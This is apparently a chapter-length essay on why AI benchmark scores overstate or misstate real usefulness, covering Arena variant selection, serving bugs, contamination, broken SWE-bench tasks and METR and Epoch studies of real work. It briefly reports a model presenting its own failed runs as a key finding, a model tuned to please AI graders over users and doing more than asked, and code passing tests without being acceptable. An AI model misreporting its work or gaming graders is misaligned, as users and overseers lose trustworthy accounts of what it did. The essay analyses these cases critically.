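P(all ten below z) = Φ(z)¹⁰,

where Φ(z) is the chance that a single error is below z. The highest error has an even chance of exceeding z when Φ(z)¹⁰ = 0.5. Φ(z) is then 0.933, and z is 1.50. The average of the highest error is slightly greater, at 1.54. So the company will typically publish a score about one and a half standard errors above the truth, without having improved anything. With two variants the average excess is 0.56 standard errors, and with 27 it is about 2.0.

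The gain from picking the best-scoring of several variants depends on how many votes each one receives. When a model faces opponents of similar strength whose ratings are already well known, the standard error of its rating is roughly 350 points divided by the square root of the number of votes. With 3,000 votes, the standard error is about 6 points, and the best of ten equally strong variants would gain about 10 points by chance. With 300 votes, the standard error is 20 points and the gain would be about 31. A 10-point gain could move a model up a place or two in a crowded part of the ranking, but users would hardly notice it, since a 10-point lead means winning 51.4% of the time. Neither gain is large enough to explain Maverick's thirty-place fall.

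Singh and colleagues also demonstrated the effect of luck by submitting two identical copies of a small model from Cohere, where several of them worked. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069. If Cohere had published only the higher rating, the model would have looked better. Their other main complaint was that the large companies received far more of the Arena's data, which they could use to train models to suit its voters' tastes.

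The Arena replied that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since 2024 and that every company was free to use it. It said that if one company submits more tests than another, "this does not mean the second model provider is treated unfairly". It disputed several of the paper's figures and rejected a simulation of how private testing raises scores, comparing the argument to a complaint that the best shooter in a basketball league has a better record than the average player. On this view, an Arena rating should be higher if the company has picked a variant that people really prefer.

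That reply is right about variants that differ in quality, but not about the two identical copies. The paper's count of variants has a weakness, because the researchers identified anonymous models partly by asking them who made them, and models sometimes answer wrongly. A researcher at Google DeepMind said the paper overstated how many versions of one of its models the company had tested. Cohere also competes with the companies the paper criticizes. None of this affects the arithmetic, which applies to anyone who takes many noisy measurements and reports the highest.

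The simplest remedy is to use the private votes to choose a variant and fresh votes to rate it. The fresh votes would still reflect any real improvement, but not the lucky error that helped the variant get chosen. If the Arena keeps the old votes, new ones gradually dilute that error. Singh and colleagues asked for further changes, including a limit on private variants and a ban on withdrawing their scores. The Arena refused to publish scores for unreleased models because nobody outside could check them, but said it would change how it chooses which models to show to voters.

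Under the rules that followed these disputes, the public leaderboard can list only models that the public can use, whether as downloadable weights, through a programming interface or in an app. The Arena tightened its policy after the Maverick episode so that others could test the model that earned a rating. Companies may still test unreleased models under code names and see the results privately. The rules are better at preventing companies from swapping one version for another than at preventing them from picking lucky scores.

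### When the service is worse than the model

Users can also get a worse model than the one benchmarked because the company is running it badly. In August and early September 2025, many users of Anthropic's Claude complained that its answers had deteriorated. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the problem at first looked like normal variation. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), published on 17 September, confirmed the deterioration.

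Three faults overlapped. In one, which began on 5 August, Anthropic's system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. At first this affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine change on 29 August made the fault much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers during this period.

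The second fault began on 25 August, when a wrong setting on some servers made the models occasionally produce text that was out of place, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English reply, or obvious errors in code. The third affected the step in which the system picks the next word from the most probable candidates. A hidden bug in the software that prepares programs for Google's AI chips sometimes left out the most probable word. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it affected some requests to other models.

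Anthropic's evaluations had not shown the decline, partly, the company said, because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Another likely reason is that the first fault was small. Early in August, a benchmark score would have dropped by at most 0.8 points even if every misrouted answer had been wrong. That is too small to detect in a single run of a 500-task benchmark, where the standard error of an 80% score is 1.8 points. In the worst hour, if the fault had ruined one in five of the affected answers that would otherwise have been correct, the score would have fallen by about 2.6 points, which is still hard to distinguish from chance.

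Individual users could notice a problem that was hard to see in the average. Once the system had sent a person's request to a wrong server, it tended to send their later requests there too, so a few people kept having problems while others saw nothing unusual. On Google's Vertex AI, through which some companies use Claude, fewer than 0.0004% of requests were sent to the wrong server, and one commenter who used Claude Code through an enterprise account said that this matched their experience. Users who disagreed about whether Claude had got worse may therefore all have been reporting accurately.

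The complaints did not reveal the cause. Some users suspected Anthropic of deliberately weakening its models to save computing power. The company denied this in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025): "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." Engineers could not quickly trace the complaints to the faults because the symptoms differed between models and servers and seemed inconsistent. Anthropic admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*.

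A similar case arose with Claude Code in spring 2026, though without any faulty servers. After weeks of complaints, Anthropic published a second postmortem in April that traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. On 4 March, it had lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten waiting times. On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, the tool kept clearing it at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, which made Claude write worse code. By 20 April, it had reversed or fixed all three changes.

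Two of these changes, lower effort and lost reasoning, closely resemble what reduced GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score in the standard harness, and they apparently made Claude less useful to programmers. They did not affect the direct programming interface, which outside testers normally use to run benchmarks. A tester who repeated a benchmark through it in early April would have got the usual score, even though a programmer using Claude Code the same day could truthfully have said that the model had got worse.

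At first, Anthropic again could not reproduce the complaints in its own tests. A broader set of evaluations later showed that the instruction to be brief had lowered the score on one test by about 3%. After the 2025 faults, the company promised to run evaluations continuously on the systems its customers use. After the 2026 faults, it said that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code.

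## Contamination, tuning to the test and broken tasks

Sometimes the benchmark is wrong. Suppose a model scored 80% on a set of bugs, and a programmer tries the same version, with the same settings, on 20 similar bugs from a new project. The model fixes only ten. A model that could really fix 80% of such bugs would fix ten or fewer about 0.3% of the time, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The programmer's taste can't explain the result either, because whether a fix works isn't a matter of taste. In this case, the fourth premise of the argument from experience, that the score is wrong rather than the impression, is probably true.

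Contamination, tuning to the test and broken tasks can each make a score misstate a model's ability on the kind of task the test covers. Contamination means that the model's training data contained the test's questions or answers. Tuning to the test means that a company trains or selects models to do well on a test it knows, even if the models never see the answers. A broken task has a wrong answer key, a misleading description or a faulty grader. Contamination and tuning raise scores, while broken tasks can raise or lower them. New questions would expose contamination, but the scores could still be wrong if the same faulty grader marked the answers.

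Contamination can be accidental. Companies train models on public code, which may include the developers' fixes for SWE-bench's bugs. Benchmark questions also turn up in papers and blog posts, though training on a question alone helps a model much less than training on its answer. Some benchmark makers put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in their files so that companies can filter out any document containing it, but this filter misses a blog post that quotes a question without the string.

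Tuning is harder to separate from real improvement. A company whose model does badly on a mathematics test may train it on thousands of similar problems, which teaches the model some mathematics and also what this test's problems tend to look like. The research group Epoch AI warns that many models have had extra training on mathematical material that may overlap with MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems. Researchers call it overfitting when gains from such training do not carry over to new problems of the same kind.

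### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical regularities in monetary policy tend to break down once authorities use them for control. The popular version, Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. If a school's funding depends on exam results, its teachers will spend more time on exam technique, and the results will reveal less about what the pupils know.

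AI companies have a strong reason to target benchmark scores. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) point out in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that people now compare models mostly through press releases and company blogs instead of peer-reviewed papers, and that the companies choose which results to highlight there. Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that raising a score is expensive, but that the field has a much clearer idea of how to do it than of how to build meaningful tests of the best models.

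The earlier equation for a test score shows how the law works. In that example, the loading, which links ability to score, was 0.7. Ability accounted for 49% of the variance in scores, the test-specific part for 46% and error for 5%. Suppose a company tries many ways of training a model, the results vary in these proportions, and each part follows a bell curve. The company keeps a model that scores 2 standard deviations above average. On average, ability contributes 0.98 of that lead, the test-specific part 0.92 and error 0.10. On a new test with the same loading but a different test-specific part, the model should score 0.98 standard deviations above average. It loses about half of its lead, even though nobody cheated and no answers leaked.

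The other half remains. The expected ability of the chosen model is 0.7 × 2, or 1.4 standard deviations above average, so choosing by score did find a better model. It just found one less good than its score suggests. (Choosing the best of several private variants on the Arena exploits the error term in much the same way.)

Deliberate training for the test does more damage, because it directly raises the test-specific part of the score. If only one company does this, its model can outscore a more able one from another company. The loading of 0.7 may have been correct for older models, which nobody had trained for this test, but too high for the new ones.

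### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented faults are in the coding benchmarks that Valentine and other programmers had in mind. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, had many unfair tasks. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from the benchmark, and kept 500. This set, SWE-bench Verified, became standard in model announcements.

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures, so it audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported.

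They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. One task is to make a diagramming tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentions, so a working fix that gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. One description covers a single bug in a function for finding roots, but the tests came from a change that fixed three bugs, and models often fixed the described bug and failed on the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

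OpenAI found that 59.4% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it audited were broken, but it had audited only tasks that o3 found hard. The broken tasks number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that failed all of them and solved every other task would score about 84%. The leading model's 80.9% was therefore close to the highest score that skill alone could be expected to earn, and small differences among the top scores meant little.

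Studying the tasks a model fails also mostly reveals faults that lower scores. If a task's tests accepted a bad fix, o3 would probably have passed them consistently, and the task would not have been among the 138. So this part of the audit could hardly have shown that the scores were too high.

The evidence of inflated scores came from contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests require a new parameter called edit_only, which the description does not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from around version 4.1 of the software, so it evidently used knowledge of what the developers had later done.

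To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 was given the correct fix and had 15 turns to get details out of each model, while other models checked that its questions did not reveal too much. Each model reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini, given only a task's ID, reproduced the corrected line of code and stated where it belonged.

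OpenAI did not estimate how many points this knowledge had added to any model's score. A model that can recall a fix when questioned may not use it when working on the bug, and may have been able to fix the bug without it. The edit_only case is stronger evidence because what the model remembered appears in its reasoning.

Overly strict tests also make contamination matter more. If a test requires the function name used in the original fix, a model that remembers the fix will pass, while a capable programmer who has never seen it will choose a different name and fail. The ranking can then favor a model that remembers more over one that programs better. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination by questioning models.

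### SWE-Bench Pro and its four faults

SWE-Bench Pro has longer, more realistic tasks, which usually require a model to add a feature to a project. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automatic filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed these tasks twice. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task and counted 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

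The faults fell into four types, which do not all push scores in the same direction.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require details that the prompt does not mention | Lower, because correct work fails |
| Underspecified prompt | The prompt leaves out a requirement that the tests check | Lower, unless the model guesses or remembers it |
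| Misleading prompt | The prompt points to the wrong behavior or contradicts the tests | Lower |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little of the requested feature | Higher, because incomplete work passes |

Of these faults, only low-coverage tests usually make a model look better than it is. Low coverage was the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agents' review. Most of the broken tasks had faults that tend to make models look worse than they are, so a 30% rate of broken tasks does not confirm that models are worse than their scores.

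A pass rate of 80.3% means the model passed about 587 of the 731 tasks. The engineers counted 482 tasks as not broken, so even if the model passed all of those, it also passed at least 105 of the 249 broken ones. About 69 of the broken tasks had low-coverage tests as their main fault, so at least 36 of the passes came on tasks with a different main fault. The model may have guessed or remembered what the hidden tests required, or the engineers may have been too harsh in calling these tasks broken.

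Broken tasks cannot explain the whole rise in scores, however. Even if the early model had failed all 249 broken tasks and the later one had passed them all, the pass rate on the other 482 would still have risen from 35% to 70%. Any other assumption about the broken tasks makes the rise on the rest larger. Contamination or tuning could account for some of that rise, but a buyer would be wrong to dismiss the whole improvement because of the audit.

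OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February and withdrew the recommendation later the same year. It had chosen the benchmark mainly because models seemed to remember less of it than of another benchmark, but low contamination does not make the tests fair. Both benchmarks take their tests from real projects, whose developers wrote them to check one particular change, often after a long discussion that the model never sees. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks for testing models.

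OpenAI sells some of the models that these benchmarks rank, so it has an interest in which tests people trust. But anyone can open the public tasks and see, for example, that the tests import get_annotation, which the description doesn't mention.

### Faulty graders and changed rankings

If a broken task is impossible for every model, it lowers all the scores without changing the ranking. Suppose 30% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible, and two models solve 80% and 70% of the rest. They score 56% and 49%, so the better model still leads, but by seven points instead of ten. The ranking can change when a fault affects some models more than others.

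Graders that require a particular answer format often mark correct answers wrong. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* describes a benchmark question whose correct answer was "$5", where the grader rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00". Epoch AI found that a few older models scored between 13% and 15% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing would earn 25%. These models had not put their answers in the required form and got no credit even when they chose the right letter, so their scores don't show how well they know science.

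Correcting a benchmark's faults can change a ranking substantially. After Sanmi Koyejo and Sang Truong revised one benchmark, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place among the models compared (Stanford University, 2025). The researchers had looked for questions that unusually many models got wrong, and used a language model to help decide which ones people should check. Of the questions this method flagged, 84% were flawed.

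Even famous tests contain errors. In December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder compared the answers of 12 models on 5,406 questions from MMLU. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that 63 answers in the key were wrong. That is 1.2% of the questions, which is enough to matter when the best models are within a point of each other, but not when one model leads another by ten points.

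### Epoch's benchmark reviews

In October 2026, Epoch AI began publishing reviews of benchmarks. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes them as audits meant to give people a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. Epoch grades each benchmark Verified or Flawed, or says there is not enough information for a verdict.

Epoch graded one benchmark as Verified and three as Flawed, and could not reach a verdict on four others, in the batch announced on 23 October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Four graded benchmarks are too few to estimate how many are flawed in general, especially as Epoch may have started with tests that people already doubted. The four without a verdict are also a concern, since a buyer cannot tell whether to trust their scores.

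SWE-bench Verified is graded Flawed, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Readers can't tell from the grade whether the benchmark's scores are too high or too low unless they also know which faults the reviewers found and how many tasks have them. Epoch runs only the 484 of the 500 tasks that it has validated on its own computers, so its scores are not exactly comparable with those from the full set.

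### How a fresh test exposes inflation

Auditors can find a bad grader by reading the tasks, but they can't tell that way whether a model has seen the tasks before. To check for that, researchers can write new tasks of the same kind and difficulty and compare each model's scores on the old and new tasks. If the new tasks turn out to be harder, all models should score somewhat lower. If some models' scores fall much further than those of other models of similar ability, memorization or tuning probably raised their old scores.

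The classic example is GSM1k, which Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI made in 2024 because they suspected that models had already seen the grade-school math problems in GSM8K. They had people write about 1,200 new problems without help from language models, and matched them to the old ones in number of steps, size of answers and how often people solved them.

Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. For a model that solves about 80% of problems, chance would typically produce a difference of only 1.6 points between two sets of this size, so 8 points is far too much to be luck. Some families of models did worse on the new problems at almost every size, but the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed little or no drop. Models that were better at reproducing GSM8K's text also tended to drop further, which suggests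 that they had memorized part of it. Both sides of the dispute over benchmarks can use this result, because some scores were inflated, but only modestly, and least in the models most people used.

Epoch's SpireClimb benchmark has models play Slay the Spire, a strategy video game that is almost ten years old. The models' training data contains a great deal about the game, so Epoch also had them play the sequel, which came out in 2026. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its games at the original's hardest setting and 35% at the sequel's.

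Astra scored higher on the sequel than on the original, but the sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the higher score does not prove that knowing the original was no help. Top human players win an estimated 85% of games in the original and about 95% in the sequel, which improves their odds from 5.7 wins per loss to 19, a factor of about 3.4. If Astra's odds had improved by the same factor, it would have won about 41% of its games in the sequel. It won 35%, so knowledge of the original may have raised its score on that game a little. But the human figures are estimates, and people and models may not benefit equally from an easier setting. Astra's result on the sequel is still evidence against the idea that it was only repeating strategies it had read about the original.

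An easier method is to reword old questions, but a model can fail a reworded question without having memorized the original. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, gave models new, easy questions in families of four. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to succeed consistently across a family. Unreliability explains most of that drop. A model with a 97% chance on each of four questions gets all four right only 89% of the time if its errors are independent. So researchers who reword a benchmark also need to know how often the model fails when they repeat the original wording.

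Private tests protect against contamination for longer than public ones, but outsiders cannot read the tasks, so a faulty grader may go unnoticed for years. Testing a model that runs on a company's servers also means sending the company the questions, though usually not the answers.

### Why cheating is not the whole explanation

Several commenters on Valentine's post offered evidence about his suspicion that the labs were cheating. One pointed to Kagi, a subscription search engine that tests language models on its own unpublished questions. Its ranking looked much like the public ones. Among models that do not reason at length before answering, GPT-4.5 led in February 2025 with 69%, followed by Gemini 2.0 Pro with 61%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 53%, GPT-4o with 48% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 44%.

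If the public scores had come mainly from memorized answers, the models should have done badly on Kagi's questions, or at least ranked quite differently. But the test may have had as few as 62 questions, the minimum that the person who described it worked out from the spacing of the scores. In that case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered only six more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could easily be luck. That comparison matters because Valentine's complaint was about the models released after Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

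Another commenter objected that Kagi's questions are short puzzles too. In one, the model has to work out which letters a word turns into when every key on the keyboard shifts to the right. A model could be good at these without cheating and still be unable to find a security hole in a large program. That is true, but it supports Valentine's second explanation, that the tests do not reflect usefulness, rather than the suspicion of cheating.

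A Google DeepMind employee also replied, saying that the company takes cheating very seriously and has several lines of defense to keep test data out of training. He did not work on that part of training, but he had looked into it the year before, when people accused the company of contamination after finding a canary string. He had read the internal rules and talked to the lead engineer. He said that some leaks were still possible, because papers and blog posts quote test questions without marking them, but that they were not intentional.

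He was more critical of tuning. The company does work on raising its scores on well-known benchmarks, and he thought there was probably "a certain amount of overfitting going on", particularly on the Arena, and not only at Google. Because an employee has reason to defend his employer, this admission is more convincing than his denial. It also fits Goodhart's law. Even if a company keeps every test answer out of its training data, tuning can still produce scores that overstate its models' abilities.

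### What a complaint can show

If many programmers report that a high-scoring model fails at their work, somebody should audit the benchmark, but the reports do not show what is wrong with it, or whether anything is. A disappointed user cannot tell whether the model memorized the benchmark's answers, passed lenient tests, or is good but was given unsuitable prompts. Another person working on automated security testing replied to Valentine that he had seen the same pattern, with large gains from three versions of Claude and little from other models. Like Valentine's team, his did not know the cause, and was still debating whether OpenAI's reasoning models lacked the ability or just needed different prompts.

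Complaints also draw attention only to tests that are too lenient. Programmers notice when a model with a high score fails at their work, but few would suspect a benchmark of being too strict because a model with a mediocre score did well. Yet the audits of both coding benchmarks found many tasks with overly strict tests. An auditor who looked only for what users complain about would remove the lenient tests and keep the overly strict ones, leaving a benchmark that underrates the models.

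A complaint is more useful when it includes the tasks. The programmer whose model fixed ten out of 20 bugs has run a small, fresh test, and anyone can repeat it if the programmer publishes the bugs, the settings and the rule for deciding what counts as a fix. If several models do equally badly, the bugs may be harder than the benchmark's. If one model's score drops much further than its rivals' scores, contamination or tuning is the likelier explanation, and auditors can question that model about the benchmark's tasks, as OpenAI did.

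Practitioners could more easily work out why a model disappoints them if benchmark makers published more. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". A leaderboard would have to publish the results of its audits and leakage checks, the hidden requirements in its tests, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. The second score would be particularly useful for diagnosis. If a model scores 80% on the whole benchmark and 60% on the clean tasks, the faulty tasks have probably inflated its score. If it scores 80% on both, the cause probably lies elsewhere, perhaps in the difference between passing even sound tests and writing code that a project's maintainers will accept.

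## Models that pass the test and fail the work

The tests that grade a bug fix on SWE-bench check how the repaired software behaves, but not whether other programmers can read the new code or whether it repeats something already in the project. An open-source project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, consider all of this. They may therefore send back a fix that earned full credit on the benchmark, even if the task had no faults and the model had never seen the answer.

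A programmer who sends back such a fix will probably think the model is worse than its score indicates. That impression is stronger evidence if the programmer doesn't know who wrote the fix, answers the same question about every fix, and also judges some fixes written by people. Judgements collected this way can serve as a criterion for checking the benchmark's scores.

### Four maintainers and 296 changes

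In March 2026, METR published a study of SWE-bench Verified that used all three controls. METR paid four maintainers to review 296 changes that five models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's twelve projects. Two work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one on pytest, a testing tool. The oldest model was the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The benchmark's grader had passed 265 of the changes and failed the other 31.

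The maintainers worked on GitHub, where they normally review code, and METR did not tell them where any change came from. They also reviewed 47 fixes by human developers that the projects had merged into their code. For each change, they said whether they would merge it or ask for corrections, and gave their main reason. METR asked them to overlook missing tests because nobody had asked the models to write any, which made the review slightly more lenient than a real one.

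The maintainers would have merged only about 68% of the human fixes, although their own projects had accepted all of them. Reviewers evidently refuse some good work, so it would be unfair to expect 100% from a model. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's attempts, its adjusted rate would be 50%, or half the rate for human fixes.

METR assumed that the maintainers would refuse nearly every change that failed the grader, and didn't ask them about those changes. On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the grader's pass rate. The standard error was 2.7, so the true gap is probably between 19 and 29 points. The five models had passed the grader in about 56% of their attempts (265 of 475). Subtracting 24 points leaves 32%, so the maintainers would have refused about 43% of the passing changes. Without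 the adjustment, the gap is 34.9 points and the maintainers would have refused about 63%. METR's summary is that roughly half of the passing changes would not be accepted.

The 68% comes from only 47 fixes, so its standard error is about 7 points. The true figure could easily be as low as 55% or as high as 81%, and METR did not allow for this uncertainty. The gap would still be substantial in either case, at about 18 points if the true figure is 55% and about 30 if it is 81%.

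Dividing by 68% also assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good changes but never accept bad ones. If they accepted 10% of the bad ones, a model with an acceptance rate of 34% would have written good changes only about 41% of the time (0.68 × 0.41 + 0.10 × 0.59 ≈ 0.34), and the adjusted rate of 50% would be too high. But the maintainers may have recognized some of the human fixes, which had been in their projects for years. That would have raised the 68% and made the adjusted rates too low.

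METR also applied a more lenient standard, counting a change as a success if the maintainers thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human fixes met that standard, but the models still scored roughly half of what the grader gave them. Maintainers' objections to final details therefore don't fully explain the gap.

### Why the maintainers refused

The maintainers gave three main reasons for refusing changes. Some changes did not fix the bug properly, some fixed it but broke something else, and some worked but were badly written, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's standards.

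These reasons undermine different interpretations of the score. If a change passed the grader without fixing the bug, it was graded wrongly, and the score is too high even as a measure of bug-fixing. If the change worked but was hard to read, the grading was correct as far as it went, and the score misleads only people who take it to measure the writing of usable code. In Messick's terms, the first fault is construct-irrelevant variance if lax tests help some models more than others, and the second is construct underrepresentation.

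The reasons also changed from model to model. Maintainers accepted many more changes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from 3.5 Sonnet. That doesn't fit well with Valentine's report of little improvement between those models, although his company was looking for security holes, not fixing reported bugs. The change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 fits his complaint much better. Opus 4 passed the grader on 60 of the 95 tasks, up from 51, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work. Many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now passed them with poor code.

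The grader scored GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost the same, with 61 and 63 passes. But the maintainers found GPT-5 considerably weaker in code quality than Anthropic's models. A programmer who preferred Claude would have had a good reason that the benchmark did not measure.

METR found much weaker evidence that acceptance was improving more slowly than scores. The adjusted acceptance rate rose by 9.6 points a year less than the pass rate, with a standard error of 5.5, which is not statistically significant by the usual threshold. When METR left out GPT-5, which was not the leading model when it was released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn alone, acceptance appeared to rise faster than scores. The study therefore shows that scores overstated how much of the models' work was ready to merge, but it does not show that the overstatement was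 growing.

METR objected to inferring from a score of 60% that a model can resolve 60% of real bug reports by itself. It warned against concluding that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, since they had a single attempt and better instructions might have solved many of the problems with style. It also warned against concluding that benchmarks carry no signal or that people should stop using them to compare models.

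### Epoch tests models on its own work

Bug-fixing is a small part of most jobs. In February 2026, Epoch AI described how one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to have AI agents do his regular work, and the agents failed every task. In October, the group repeated the exercise with more models and more kinds of work.

Mantell and Stewart describe a test in which six models received 11 tasks like those that Epoch's staff do. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of research projects. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, along with a workspace and its own Google account. It had one attempt at each task, without help.

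Epoch graded the results by hand against the requirements it would set for an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, meeting 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would hand over a task only if a model met every requirement, and it would have rejected or returned all of this work if a person had submitted it.

The requirements also differ in difficulty, so a model can score points on the easy ones. Hong and colleagues found that the models could suggest promising directions for research but struggled to turn them into useful experiments. In one pilot study, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the tested models' output length that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An automatic check that the program ran and produced a report would not have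 caught this mistake.

In a second example, from graphic design, Fable 5.1 had many samples of Epoch's style to work from but crammed so much information into a chart that readers could not easily see the point. Epoch's designer produced a simple one. In general, the models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that called for judgement.

In November, Epoch tested six models again, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when analyzing a data center. In the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work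 by people, which suggests they may have trouble finding and correcting their own mistakes.

No model met the standard on any task, but this is less damning than it sounds. Epoch had earlier removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch removes each task once a model can do it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail. The average scores are more informative because they can show improvement before any model reaches 100%.

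On those averages, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. Yet the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. The November issue of *The Epoch Brief* gives Fable 5.2's score as 174, a record at the time (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Astra, released a few days later, matched that score.

In October, GPT-6 Astra scored 169 on Epoch's index and Fable 5.1 scored 166. Both companies' new models have since gained at least five points. Fable's average on Epoch's work rose from 65% to 82%, while Astra's stayed at 65%. The two rounds may not be strictly comparable, but if they are, similar gains on the index came with a large improvement at work for one company's model and none for the other's.

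One possible explanation is that models with the same overall score have different strengths. Before Epoch revised its index figures, Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164. It had set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering. A model that ranks highly because of its mathematics score might well disappoint an organization that needs charts and reports. But GPT-6 Astra had this profile and still tied with Fable 5.1 on Epoch's work in October, so the explanation does not easily account for the 17 points in November.

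### What users said of Astra

Users of GPT-6.2 Astra complained of much the same problem that Epoch's graders found. Mowshowitz summed up the reports by rating the model very high on intelligence and very low on wisdom. In his view, it is highly useful to people who can set up a task so that it needs no wisdom. He also thought Astra was good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, even when this was not what the user intended, and that it often did more than it was asked to. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded at the launch that the company still had work to do on making its models "nice to work with".

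Fable 5.2 had a warmer reception. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Ethan Mollick, who had found Astra unstable and strange, called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI (artificial general intelligence). Because Mollick judged both models, a general tendency to be harsh or generous cannot explain the difference. But he knew which model he was using and may have given them different work. Mowshowitz added that for most everyday purposes, Fable 5.2 would not be noticeably better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5.

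Informal use and grading against written requirements are quite different methods, and both put Fable 5.2 ahead of a model with nearly the same index score. Campbell and Fiske looked for this kind of agreement between methods. Here, it makes it much less likely that the users were only reacting to Astra's tone or repeating one another.

However, another test of professional work gave the opposite ranking. The research firm SemiAnalysis and 14 specialist partners wrote 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked Astra first overall, although it did badly at software engineering. Mowshowitz says Astra was substantially ahead of Fable 5.2. Its largest gain was on tasks meant to test alignment, where it scored 37.6% and Fable scored 9.3%. SemiAnalysis attributed much of that gain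 to health-care and insurance tasks in which Astra asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data.

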